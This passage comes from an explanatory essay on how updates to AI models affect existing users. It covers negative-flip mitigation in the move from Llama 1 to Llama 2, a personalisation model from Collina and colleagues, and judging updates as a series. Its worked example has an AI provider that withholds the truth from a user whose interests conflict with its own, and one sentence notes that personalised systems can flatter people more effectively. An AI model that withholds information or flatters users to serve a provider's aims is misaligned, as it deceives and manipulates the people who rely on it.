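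Training can also aim directly at preserving the old model's correct answers, unlike Pareto-Lenient Consensus, which tolerates some losses. Echterhoff and colleagues add a small set of extra weights to the new model. They train these weights to match the new model on each word the weights already predict correctly, and the old model on each word they get wrong. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips, where the new model gets a question wrong that the old one got right, from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of questions on a test of everyday situations. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 79.5 percent.

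The method worked much less well when the old model was weak. For one model that had solved only 3 percent of a set of maths problems, it hardly reduced the flips and lowered the new version's accuracy by 3 points. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes another drawback, this time in image recognition. Protecting the categories that a model already knows can make it worse at learning new ones, which leaves people who need the new categories worse off.

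### What personalisation can protect

With a personalised system, a developer can make answers shorter for one user and leave them unchanged for another. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse how personalisation affects existing users when a new user arrives. In their model, AI providers have their own aims, such as selling a particular drug, and users choose which provider to consult.

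They give an example of how a newcomer can hurt existing users of a shared system. Two situations are equally likely, and only the provider knows which is real. A user gets 1 point for acting correctly in the real situation, or 2/3 of a point for playing safe. Guessing would give her 1/2 a point on average, so without information she plays safe. The provider benefits more when she acts correctly, so it tells her the truth.

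Then a second user arrives with the same choices, but the provider benefits when he chooses the safe option. A shared system has to treat both users the same way, while a personalised one could inform only the first.

| What the provider does | First user | Second user | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs both | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Informs neither | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Informs only the first (personalised) | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

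Under the shared system, the provider does best by informing neither user, so the first user drops from 1 point to 2/3 of a point because the second joined. With personalisation, she keeps the full point. Collina and colleagues prove that existing users of competing personalised systems keep the same guaranteed minimum no matter who joins, as long as each user's interests match some mix of what the providers want.

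This is encouraging, but weaker than a Pareto guarantee. Someone who was doing better than the guaranteed minimum can still fall to it. The theorem guarantees nothing for the newcomer, whom the provider in the table leaves uninformed. A provider has to know who its users are and remember something about them to personalise, which is a drawback for anyone who values privacy. It can also use what it remembers to flatter each person more effectively. And personalisation doesn't protect people outside the service, since the fraudster also gets a system adapted to his needs.

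### One update or a whole series

A developer that rejected every update that made any user worse off might never replace the first model it released. Suppose that model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and each of ten updates fixes the answers to 5 percent of all questions and breaks the answers to 3 percent. After all ten, the model answers 90 percent correctly. Requiring each update to be a Pareto improvement would probably have blocked all ten, leaving users with 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

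Hicks's defence of the compensation test suggests judging the whole series of updates *ex ante* instead, because users who can't tell which updates will hurt them can all expect to gain overall. This seems reasonable for routine changes in accuracy, where each loss is small and the next update may reverse it.

It fits the GPT-4o case less well. Users attached to that model knew in advance that its removal would hurt them, so they couldn't expect to gain from it as other users could. Better answers about spreadsheets may never make up for losing a companion. And if a developer chooses updates by their results on common tasks, people who speak a rare language or use specialised software may lose out with every update, for much the same reason that the reward model gave too little weight to courtesy.

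A developer could therefore judge ordinary updates as a series and apply stricter limits where a loss might be severe or hard to reverse, such as a change in how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis. It would still have to decide how severe is too severe without help from the Pareto test. To check whether the series was working, it could follow the same users through several updates and ask each whether they would rather go back to the first version. To find harm to people who never use the system, it would need other sources, such as reports of fraud and harassment.
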